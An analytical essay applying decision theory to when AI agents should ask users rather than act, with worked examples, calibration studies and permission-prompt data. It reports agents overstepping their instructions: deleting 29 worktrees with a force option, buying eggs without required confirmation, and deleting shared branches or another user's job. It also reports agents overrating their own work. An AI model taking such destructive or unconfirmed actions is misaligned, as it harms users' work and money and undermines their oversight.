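# When an AI Assistant Should Ask Rather Than Act: Decision Theory and the Legal Standard

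## The choice between asking and acting

An AI assistant is a computer program that carries out instructions given in ordinary language. Today's assistants run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many can open files, run commands, fill in web forms and spend money as well as reply. People in the field call an assistant that can do such things an agent. Instructions to an agent nearly always leave something unspecified, as instructions between people do, and the agent can either guess what the user meant or ask. A wrong guess may waste a morning of the user's work or do much more harm, while every question takes a little of the user's time. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to weigh the risk of guessing wrong against the burden of being asked.

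Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to book a flight to London that doesn't state a budget, a departure time or whether the user would accept a layover. They argue that even a more capable model would have to ask, because the missing facts have to come from outside the model. This is slightly too strong, because a user's past choices are also evidence of what they want. *Value of Information* itself includes an experiment in which the agent sees which flights the user picked in five earlier rounds. An assistant can often learn some of what is missing from old bookings, file dates and earlier messages before asking the user. It can rarely learn everything this way, and the choice between asking and acting concerns what it still doesn't know.

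The assistant then has four options. It can act on the reading it considers most probable, ask the user, do nothing until the user says more, or take a safer step. A safer step is one that serves the user fairly well on every likely reading, such as booking a refundable ticket or archiving files instead of deleting them.

All four appear in LookOut, a program Horvitz describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if middling, it asked; and if high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When the message gave no clear day or time, LookOut showed the most likely week and let the user choose. In such cases Horvitz prefers "doing less" but doing it correctly, because a small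 step in the right direction still helps and spares the user from undoing a bad guess.

Asking about every gap in a request would burden the user. Horvitz lists bothering a user needlessly among the harms a designer has to count, and Dong and colleagues add that an agent that asks too many questions defeats its own purpose. Answering eight questions about a flight, for example, can take as much effort as booking it. The assistant therefore needs a few quantities to decide which gaps deserve a question.

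### Intent, belief and expected utility

Intent is what the user wants done. The problem arises entirely because the instruction reveals only part of it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that begins without knowing the intent, receives a request that only partly discloses it, and can learn more from answers to its questions. The assistant may also learn from a correction, which is anything the user says or does to fix a wrong action after the assistant has taken it.

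In this literature, an assistant's "belief" is the set of probabilities it assigns to the user's possible intents, such as a 90% chance that the user wants one thing and a 10% chance that they want another. Using the term doesn't imply any claim about what goes on inside the machine. The probabilities change with new evidence. For example, if a user mentions a tight budget, it becomes more likely that they want the cheap flight and less likely that they want the business-class seat.

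Utility is the value of an outcome to the user on some common scale. Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, but dollars work just as well and are easier to argue about. The assistant doesn't know which outcome an action will produce, because that depends on the user's intent, so it works with expected utility. To calculate this, it multiplies the action's value under each possible intent by that intent's probability and adds up the results. Asking takes the user's time and attention, and the delay can set back the task. These losses are measured on the same scale. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the effort of reading the question as well as writing the answer.

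Dong and colleagues sort the same material under three headings useful for discussing real cases. Ambiguity is how unsure the agent is about the user's intent, task risk is how bad a wrong action would be, and cognitive load is how much mental effort the question requires of the user. A request can be very ambiguous with almost nothing at stake, such as which of three similar photographs to put on a slide, or nearly clear with a great deal at stake. Intuition tends to go wrong with the second kind.

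### The Harbour folder

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "clean up the Harbour project folder" after the project has ended. The assistant has looked at the folder and at what the user has written about it, and two interpretations remain. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to "delete it permanently" and 0.1 to "archive it".

Deleting the folder is worth $20 to the user if they wanted it deleted, but leaves them $1,000 worse off if they didn't, because the files are gone. Archiving the folder hides it but keeps every file. This is worth $20 if the user only wanted the folder out of the way. If they wanted it deleted, archiving is worth $12, because the files still take up space and someone may have to deal with them later. Doing nothing is worth $0 in either case.

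| What the assistant does | User wanted it deleted (0.9) | User wanted it kept (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 20 | −1,000 | −82 |
| Archive | 12 | 20 | 12.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the value for deleting is (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × −1,000) = −82, and the value for archiving is (0.9 × 12) + (0.1 × 20) = 12.8.

Suppose a hundred users all give this instruction in the same circumstances. If the assistant deletes every folder, ninety users gain 20 dollars each, 1,800 in all, and ten lose 1,000 each, 10,000 in all. The group loses 8,200 dollars, an average of 82 per user. If the assistant archives every folder, the ninety gain 12 dollars each and the ten gain 20 each, so the group gains 1,280 dollars. The ninety have grounds for a mild complaint, since each gets 8 dollars less than deletion would have given them, but archiving spares the other ten a loss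 of 1,000 dollars each.

Deleting the folder is the worst option, well below doing nothing, even though the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the user wants it deleted. Identifying the most probable intent is therefore not enough to identify the best action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise observe that in their own model, because an action can be partly right, earning the most reward does not come down to discovering what the user meant. Archiving, for example, does well without the assistant having to find out whether the user wants the folder deleted.

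The example also shows why an assistant should not go by confidence alone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say it is common to ask questions until uncertainty drops to a set level and then act. An assistant that acts at 85 per cent confidence would delete the Harbour folder without asking. Now suppose the user has a backup, so a mistaken deletion costs 10 dollars of annoyance instead of 1,000. The probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1, but deleting is now worth 18 minus 1, or 17, and beats archiving. No single confidence threshold gives the right answer in both cases, which is roughly why Dong and colleagues call such thresholds brittle.

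The remaining option is to ask the user which of the two readings is right, at a cost of 2 dollars whatever the answer. Whether the answer is worth more than that depends on what the assistant would do after hearing it. The answer's worth is called the value of information, and it needs a separate calculation.

The figures are invented and simplified. Real instructions have more than two readings, and assistants have no reliable list of probabilities for them. The values in the table don't allow for a user who notices the action at once and objects. They also reflect only what matters to the user. If a colleague keeps the only copy of something in the Harbour folder, the colleague's loss counts only as far as the user cares about it. This is a reasonable way to model helpfulness, but it is a doubtful way to decide who owes what to whom.

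### Where the calculation comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both cite Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966) for the value of information, which these decision theorists treated as something one can compute before having the information. In 1999 Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, applied expected utility to office software and scored a dialogue with the user as an option alongside acting and holding back. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized the relation between user and assistant as the assistance game, a model in which the two share one goal that only the human knows at the start. Interest returned with language-model agents, and by 2025 several groups were training models to ask better questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this work usually applies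 one fixed penalty to every question and assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant commits to an answer. The methods in the two 2026 papers leave the model unchanged and redo the calculation for each request, prompting a language model for the probabilities and using it to simulate what the user might reply. The arithmetic is close to Horvitz's, but it now covers requests that no programmer foresaw, whereas his LookOut system checked emails for a single goal.

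### Twenty-nine worktrees

A case much like the Harbour folder occurred in 2026. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes how he lost several pieces of unfinished work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Git records the history of a software project, and a worktree is an extra working copy of the project in its own folder. Gaubert asked the agent to remove a stale worktree whose folder was already gone from the disk. The agent did so, then noted that he had about thirty worktrees and offered to remove "the ones you don't need anymore". Gaubert told it to go ahead.

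He meant for the agent to work out which worktrees were stale and perhaps show him a list. Instead it ran a loop that removed all 29, using an option (`--force`) that overrides Git's refusal to delete a worktree containing uncommitted changes. The versions he had already committed to the project's history survived, but the loop deleted the half-finished features in the working copies, and Git had no other copy of them.

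Gaubert blames himself, writing that the agent took his words literally and that he didn't mean what he had said. That seems too generous to the agent. The offer he accepted covered only the worktrees he no longer needed, and neither he nor the agent had settled which those were. He had not told it to spare anything, so it broke no express instruction. But it took "the ones you don't need" to mean all of them, and acted on that reading when Gaubert meant something else.

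The agent did ask Gaubert whether he wanted a clean-up, but he would have said yes whether he meant "delete everything" or "delete the stale ones", so his answer didn't show which he meant. Asking which worktrees he still used would have helped, as would showing him a list, which Gaubert says any human developer would have done first. Even without asking him anything, it would have been safer to run the same loop without `--force`, because Git would then have refused to delete any worktree with unsaved work.

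Gaubert also had a last chance to stop it. Claude Code displays the commands it is about to run, but he admits that after weeks of good results he had been approving them without reading them. He now reads them, which he estimates takes about ten seconds per action. The only source for all this is his own account on the blog of his employer, the software company Mergify, and he doesn't estimate the value of the lost work. But the account is more credible because it includes the commands and reflects badly on him.

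A better-documented case involved a smaller loss. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler reports that he asked Operator, an agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He only wanted a price, but after he walked away from his computer, Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, of which $13.19 was for the eggs and the rest for delivery, fees and a tip. This is a less clear example of the choice between asking and acting than Gaubert's, because OpenAI already required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and the agent failed to do so. OpenAI called the purchase a mistake and said it was working on fixes, including better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default.

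Either the user who gave the loose instruction or the company whose agent guessed must bear a loss like Fowler's or Gaubert's. A user who wants the company to pay will argue that the agent should have asked. To decide that, a court needs a test that separates the questions an agent had a duty to ask from those that would only have wasted the user's time.

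## Estimating the probabilities, the losses and the cost of a question

The Harbour example assumed three numbers: a 90 per cent chance that the user wanted the folder deleted, a loss of 1,000 dollars if they didn't, and a cost of 2 dollars for asking. A real assistant has to estimate all three, usually from little evidence, and errors in those estimates can lead it to the wrong decision.

### From evidence to probabilities

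Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. It combines how probable each intent was before the evidence, called the prior, with how likely the evidence would be if the user had that intent.

Suppose 400 users tell an assistant to clean up the folder of a finished project. Of these, 300 want it deleted and 100 want it archived. The assistant then looks for messages in which the user complains about a full disk. If 30 per cent of those who want deletion have written one, and 10 per cent of those who want archiving, that makes 90 users and 10 users. So among the 100 who complained, 90 want the folder deleted, which is where the 0.9 comes from. As a formula:

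P(delete, given a complaint) = (0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.9

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has counted those 400 users. A prior that suits software engineers may be badly wrong for a law firm, where people rarely delete anything. It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the user complains about the disk again the next day and the assistant treats this as new evidence, the odds on deletion rise from 9:1 to 27:1, a probability of 96 per cent, though the assistant has learned almost nothing.

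Because nobody can list everything a user might mean, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a short list. In the question-answering version of their method, REVOIR, the model writes five distinct readings of the conversation so far. In response to a second prompt, it scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits what the user has said, and the program divides each score by the total to get probabilities. REVOIR rescores the readings after every message and can drop those that no longer fit. Language models also assign an internal probability to any piece of text, but the researchers point out that these numbers often change with typos and sentence length, which have nothing to do with what the user wants.

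Dividing the scores by their total makes them add up to 1, but it doesn't make them accurate. If the model gives deletion a 9 and archiving a 6 because both seem plausible, the resulting probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, whether or not deletion is one and a half times as likely. Near-duplicates also distort the result. If "delete the folder" and "remove the folder for good" are listed separately and each scores 9, while archiving scores 6, deletion's combined probability rises to 0.75. The scoring prompt also has no separate place for the prior, so a rare reading that fits the words well can score as high as a common one.

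Dong and colleagues ask the model for the probabilities directly. In their flight experiment, they name a feature of the flight in the prompt and ask for the probability of each preference the user might have about it, in numbers that add up to 1. To find out how an answer would change these probabilities, they add the question and an imagined answer to the conversation and ask again.

Nothing guarantees that the model's probabilities will follow Bayes' rule. Before the assistant looks for a complaint about the disk, the probability that the user wants deletion is 75 per cent. It rises to 90 if there is a complaint and falls to 70 if there isn't, because 210 of the 300 users who didn't complain want deletion. A model that answers the two prompts separately might say 90 and 80. Those can't both be right if it started at 75, because the search can't raise the probability both when it finds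 a complaint and when it doesn't. A designer can check for this inconsistency without knowing what any user wanted.

### Calibration

An assistant's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be inaccurate. An assistant is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the readings it rates at 90 per cent turn out to be what the user meant. Dong and colleagues found their two models reasonably calibrated when guessing an animal from a list of a hundred, but less so when choosing among 15 diseases, which they suspect is because symptoms are complicated and noisy. They could check only the top guess, because the true probabilities of the other candidates were unknown. That check would be enough with two possible readings, but with five it doesn't show whether the model has divided the remaining 10 per cent sensibly between a harmless reading and a ruinous one.

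Newer evidence on other kinds of question is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and how sure they were of each answer. Its main measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and reported 25 per cent each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about level with the single human volunteer at 0.105. Five models scored worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, so a developer who uses a small model for the estimates to save money may get poor probabilities. The Brier score also rewards a model for knowing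 more answers, so it isn't a pure test of calibration.

Coding agents do much worse when they judge their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same models review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
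|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a number reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction worked far better, cutting the average gap between stated and actual success rates to one percentage point. But the model's estimates had barely distinguished its successes from its failures, and this kind of correction can't change that. If a corrected model gives an estimate of about 35 per cent for nearly every task, its estimates are right on average but little help with any particular task. An assistant has the same problem with the Harbour folder if its only information is how often users in general want deletion.

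A model's probability estimates can rank cases correctly even when the numbers are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances on 100 open conjectures in geometry, and described its estimates as "numerically miscalibrated but directionally correct". Such estimates are good enough for deciding which of two requests is more doubtful, but weighing a 10 per cent risk against a cost in dollars requires an accurate probability.

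None of these three studies asked a model what a user meant. A developer could test how well its assistant judges this by checking its own records for how often users confirmed or reversed the readings that the assistant had rated at 90 per cent. The records would overstate the assistant's accuracy, though, because a user who hasn't yet noticed a missing folder looks the same in them as a satisfied one.

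### An intent missing from the list

The worst error is to leave the true intent off the list. Suppose the Harbour user wanted the drafts deleted and the final versions kept, but the assistant considers only deleting everything and archiving everything. Its probabilities for those two readings add up to 1, which leaves zero for the true one. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. More evidence may even make the assistant more confident in a wrong reading. For example, a message about cutting clutter fits what the user wants, but the assistant will count it in favour of whichever listed reading it fits better.

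Dong and colleagues' guessing games can't reveal this error, since the right animal or disease is always on the list. REVOIR can recover from it, because the model may propose new readings after each message. But the program has to ask a question first, and it calculates a question's value by simulating answers only from users who hold one of the five intents already listed. No simulated user answers "neither", so the calculation gives no value to finding out that the user's intent isn't on the list.

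A designer can reduce the problem by setting aside some probability for "something else" and by letting users answer in their own words. A user who is asked "Delete or archive?" may just pick the nearer of two wrong answers. Asking "What should be left when I've finished?" would lead them to mention the final versions. Gaubert's 29 worktrees are an example, because removing only the stale ones was an ordinary reading of his request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case at the company, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a software project). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

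### What a wrong action costs

The Harbour user's loss of 1,000 dollars could consist of 800 dollars for rebuilding the files, which takes 16 hours at 50 dollars an hour, and 200 dollars for sending a client's report late. Suppose also that a colleague keeps the only copy of a data set in the folder, and that replacing it would take 600 dollars' worth of the colleague's time.

| Outcome | Work saved or lost | Cost of delay | Value to the user | Loss to the colleague |
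|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, and the user wanted that | 20 | 0 | 20 | 600 |
| Deleted, and the user wanted it kept | −800 | −200 | −1,000 | 600 |
| Archived, and the user wanted it deleted | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Archived, and the user wanted it kept | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss depends mostly on whether anyone can recover the files. With a backup, restoring them takes 12 minutes of the user's time, worth 10 dollars. Without one, the loss is 1,000 dollars. Many systems keep deleted files for a month and then erase them. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the user notices the deletion in time, the expected loss is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 1,000), or 208 dollars. So an action the user can reverse in principle may still have a high expected loss if they might notice it too late.

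Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, 0.8 per cent were classified as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and the researchers couldn't look at the underlying data for privacy reasons. It still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample.

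Delay can also be a reason against caution. The table puts doing nothing at zero, but if the disk is full and tonight's backup will fail, leaving the folder alone until the user replies causes a loss.

In the last column of the table, the colleague loses 600 dollars even when the assistant has read the user's intent correctly. Suppose the user has copies of their own files elsewhere, but not of the colleague's. Deleting is then the better choice for the user, as it is with a backup, and an assistant that counts only the user's interests will delete the folder. Asking the user "delete or archive?" probably won't prevent the colleague's loss either, because nine users in ten will answer "delete". The assistant would have to ask a different question, such as whether anyone else uses the folder. In a similar case in Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to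 delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster, though that job could have been someone else's. The law of negligence determines whether a court would count the colleague's 600 dollars.

Neither of the 2026 methods works out losses in this much detail. Dong and colleagues set the stakes by hand, giving one point for a correct animal and ten for a correct diagnosis. Higher stakes therefore mean a larger reward for being right, with no penalty for a diagnosis that harms the patient. In REVOIR's question-answering test, a language model grades each possible answer from 0 to 1 for how well it would serve each reading of the question. On that scale, the Harbour values become 0 for wrongful deletion, 0.98 for doing nothing and 1 for full success. A grader that checks only whether the request was met would instead give doing nothing about the same mark as wrongful deletion. The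 scale works for answering questions, where a useless answer and a wrong one may be almost equally bad, but for an agent that can delete files it would need a much lower minimum.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale closer to what such an agent needs. The scale rates overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live company database at 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, at 10. It accounts for both how permanent the harm is and how far it spreads. However, the ratings only rank harms, and calculating expected utility requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another. Ten incidents rated 1, for example, are not as bad as one rated 10.

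### Whose attitude to risk

Even if the user and the developer agree on the amounts, they may disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose the assistant is right to be 99.5 per cent sure that users want the folder deleted. If it deletes the folders of 200 users, 199 gain 20 dollars each and one loses 1,000, a total gain of 2,980 dollars. If it archives them instead, the total gain is 2,408. Deletion is better by nearly 3 dollars a user on average, and a developer with millions of users can rely on that average. But each user has only one Harbour folder, and might give up 3 dollars to avoid a 1-in-200 chance of losing 1,000, as people do when they buy insurance.

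The user's tolerance for risk should govern, because the user bears the loss. An assistance game ensures this by defining the assistant's reward as the user's own. In practice, the developer sets the numbers or chooses a default in their place. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode an automated check decides which commands may run, whereas previously the user approved each one. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company also has an interest in speed, and says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. A developer can't know each user's tolerance for risk in advance, but it can ask once and save the answer, which interrupts the user much less than asking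 about every folder.

### The price of a question

At 50 dollars an hour, the 2 dollars for the Harbour question pay for a little under two and a half minutes of the user's time, enough to read the question, remember what is in the folder, answer and get back to work. A simple approval might take only the ten seconds that Gaubert allows for reading a command, which would cost about 14 cents. The cost also depends on what the user was doing when the question arrived. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Eric Horvitz and Johnson Apacible of Microsoft Research built models that used signs such as computer activity and calendar entries to estimate the expected cost of interrupting a particular person.

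A question causes little delay while the user is still at the screen. In Anthropic's February study, half of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user would usually be nearby to answer. One in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports the complaint that constant approvals keep users from starting a large task and walking away. If the agent asks about the Harbour folder just after the user has left for the night, the two-minute question holds up the work until morning. Asking at the start would have caused far less delay.

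Some answers also reveal things the user would rather keep private. Dong and colleagues mention medical symptoms and personal preferences, and recommend that an agent collect no more information than it needs. An assistant told to cancel a hospital appointment could clarify the user's intent by asking why, but it could also just ask whether to rebook.

The two papers from 2026 set the cost of a question in different ways. Dong and colleagues deduct a fixed amount for each question, mostly 0.01 or 0.05 points, where naming the correct animal earns one point. At 0.05, twenty questions cancel out that point. Dong and colleagues call the fixed deduction a first-order approximation and leave it to research with real users to improve on it.

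In their question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the cost of a message on its length. The user sets a word budget for each message, for example 100 words to read and 50 to write. The cost is zero within the budget, then rises steadily to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. A 150-word question would therefore have a cost of 0.5. With one small model, quadrupling both budgets raised the average number of questions from about two to between five and six.

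Counting words rightly assigns a higher cost to a rambling question. But the word budget applies to each message separately, so twenty questions of nine words each cost nothing, while a fixed charge of 2 dollars per question would bring the total to 40 dollars. Most people would find the fixed charge more accurate. Neither method accounts for the thought an answer requires. "Is this the final version?" is five words long and takes one word to answer, but the user may need to compare files for half an hour to find out. Both methods also ignore whether the user has gone home and whether the question is private.

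### Approving without reading

Both methods also treat the twentieth question like the first, although by then the user may have stopped reading. This problem predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews security research from 2010 to 2013, which found that few people read the permission screens when they install an app and that people tend to accept consent boxes that look like familiar boilerplate.

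Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software showed one plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

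Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been less careful, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 86 per cent who let the command through. Simon Willison, a programmer who comments on AI tools and isn't involved with the product, pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the commands, but agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real".

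Many users turn the prompts off. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching but supervise differently. That is plausible for an agent that drifts off course over several minutes, but watching doesn't help with a deletion that takes a second.

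*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, is more doubtful that repeated approval shows growing trust, and suggests habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving as other explanations. Poor prompts also make approval less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and lists problems with the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough to judge. One such prompt asks permission to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

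The testers' results give a rough estimate of what this loss of attention costs. Their chance of catching the dangerous command fell by 12 percentage points over about 50 prompts, or roughly a quarter of a point per prompt. If missing the command costs 1,000 dollars and the session is certain to contain one, each needless prompt costs about 2.40 dollars on top of the time it takes. If only one session in a hundred contains such a command, the cost is 2.4 cents, less than the 14 cents for reading the prompt. These estimates assume that the prompts, rather than the length of the session, caused the decline. On these figures, the loss of attention matters most in work where a disaster is fairly likely, which is also where a cautious developer would be inclined to add more prompts.

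Users may consider a question about intent more carefully than a request to run a command. The Claude Code users who approved 97 per cent of commands rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. This may be because a plan describes what is about to happen to their project in terms they understand, though plans may also just be wrong more often than commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends something similar for permission prompts, such as showing whether the user can undo the action. For the Harbour folder, that would mean asking "Delete these 340 files permanently? There is no backup" rather than showing a line of code.

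## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Horvitz first considers a simpler choice between acting and doing nothing, then adds the option of asking. The simpler choice has four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal the program suspects or doesn't, and the program either acts on it or doesn't. Suppose for now that the assistant can't archive the Harbour folder and can only delete it or leave it alone. Deleting it gains the user 20 dollars if they want it deleted and loses them 1,000 if they don't. Leaving it alone gains or loses them nothing in either case.

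If deletion is probably not what the user wants, doing nothing is better, and if it almost certainly is, deleting is better. Somewhere in between, the two expected utilities are equal. Horvitz calls this point the threshold probability, p*. Setting the two equal and solving gives:

p* = L ÷ (L + B)

L is how much worse acting is than doing nothing if the user doesn't have the goal, and B is how much better acting is if they do. For the folder, L is 1,000 and B is 20, so p* is 1,000 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.98. With a backup, L falls to 10, so p* falls to 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33.

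The threshold also depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz's examples concern a program that opens a calendar window. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises p*. It does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work, which lowers p*. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which also lowers p*.

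Horvitz then adds dialogue as a third option. If a question about the folder costs 2 dollars, the outcomes are:

| What the assistant does | User wanted it deleted | User wanted it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 20 | −1,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as told | 18 | −2 |

Asking is slightly worse than deleting if the user wanted the folder deleted, and far better if they didn't. The same formula now gives two thresholds. For choosing between doing nothing and asking, L is 2 and B is 18, so the threshold is 0.1. For choosing between asking and deleting, L is 998 and B is 2, so the threshold is 0.998. The assistant should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the folder deleted is below 0.1, delete it if the probability is above 0.998, and ask if it is in between, as it is at 0.9.

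The middle range shrinks as questions become more expensive. If this question cost more than about $19.60, the range would disappear and the assistant would return to the single threshold of 0.98.

### LookOut's thresholds

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, got its probability from a text classifier, which sorts messages by their wording. Its developers trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the user's calendar. If only one email in ten in a real inbox is about a meeting, a classifier trained on an even split will tend to put the probability too high unless somebody corrects for the difference. But LookOut could keep learning from its user. When someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it saved that message as a relevant example for later training.

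LookOut came with default utilities for the outcomes. Users could enter their own, and LookOut would recalculate the two thresholds, or they could set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still assuming some set of utilities, even if they haven't thought about them. A cautious user could also keep LookOut in manual mode and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted, to judge the settings before letting it act on its own.

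LookOut's questions were easy to ignore. If the user didn't reply, it withdrew the question after a delay that depended on how likely they were to want help. It also waited a few seconds before offering help, and longer for long messages, based on the developers' measurements of how long people read an email before turning to the calendar.

Horvitz describes the design but doesn't report testing whether it helped people get more done. The stakes were also low, since a user could close an unwanted calendar window in a second. The same calculation applies to deleting a folder, but a badly chosen threshold does much more damage there.

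### The general rule

In Horvitz's method, someone must supply the value of a dialogue in advance. This is manageable for a program with one goal and one question, but an assistant that handles any request has to work out the value of an answer from what it would do after hearing that answer. Dong and colleagues set out the calculation as follows, where b is the assistant's belief, a an action, i a possible intent, q a question and y a possible answer.

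V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(i) × U(a, i)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b after y) − V(b)

Ask q only if VoI(q) is greater than its cost.

The first line is the value of acting now, which is the expected utility of the best action under the assistant's current belief. To calculate the second, the assistant imagines each possible answer, updates its belief, finds the best action under the updated belief, and averages the resulting expected utilities, weighted by each answer's probability. The value of information is the second line minus the first. If several questions pass the test, the assistant asks the one whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, then repeats the calculation with the actual answer. Dong and colleagues allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions to keep the list of possible answers short.

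Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define "value of information" as the whole expected value after the answer, rather than the increase. They then subtract the costs and compare the result with the value of acting without asking, so the decision is the same.

Now suppose the assistant can again choose to archive the Harbour folder. At a belief of 0.9, archiving is the best action without asking and is worth 12.80 dollars. If users answer truthfully, the assistant deletes the folder for the 90 in 100 who want that and archives it for the other 10. Everyone gains 20 dollars, so the answer adds 7.20 dollars. The question costs 2 dollars, so asking leaves the user 5.20 dollars better off than archiving without asking.

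The whole 7.20 dollars comes from the ninety users who wanted deletion. Asking gets each of them a deletion worth 20 dollars instead of an archived folder worth 12. The other ten would have got the right result without the question.

The same values show at which beliefs the question pays. Write p for the probability that the user wants deletion:

- asking is worth 20 − 2 = 18, whatever p is
- archiving is worth 12p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 8p
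- deleting is worth 20p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,020p − 1,000

Asking is better than archiving when 18 is more than 20 − 8p, so p must be above 0.25. It is better than deleting when 18 is more than 1,020p − 1,000, so p must be below 1,018 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.998. The assistant should ask when p is between those two values. It can therefore make the right choice here even with a poor estimate of p, since any estimate from 0.3 to 0.99 would lead it to ask.

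*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, treats Horvitz's analysis as one instance of a more general result. Each action's expected utility, plotted against the probability, is a straight line, so the best action can change only where two lines cross. This holds even if asking, assisting and acting don't form a scale from less to more independence. In the Harbour folder example, the assistant should archive without asking when the probability that the user wants deletion is 0.2, but should ask when it is 0.3. An assistant may therefore have to switch from acting on its own to asking as it becomes more confident that the user wants deletion.

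### Why a free answer can't hurt

If a truthful answer costs nothing and leaves the available actions as they were, getting it can't lower expected utility. The proof takes a few lines. Let a be the best action on the assistant's current belief. After any answer, the assistant can still take a, so the best action after that answer is worth at least as much as a is:

V(b after y) ≥ the expected utility of a after y

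If we multiply both sides by the probability of the answer and sum over all answers, the left side becomes the expected value after asking. The right side becomes the expected utility of a on the current belief, V(b), because the revised beliefs average out to the one the assistant started with. So the expected value after asking is at least V(b), and VoI(q) can't be negative.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz explains that acting now yields the maximum of an average, while asking first yields the average of the maxima, which is always at least as large.

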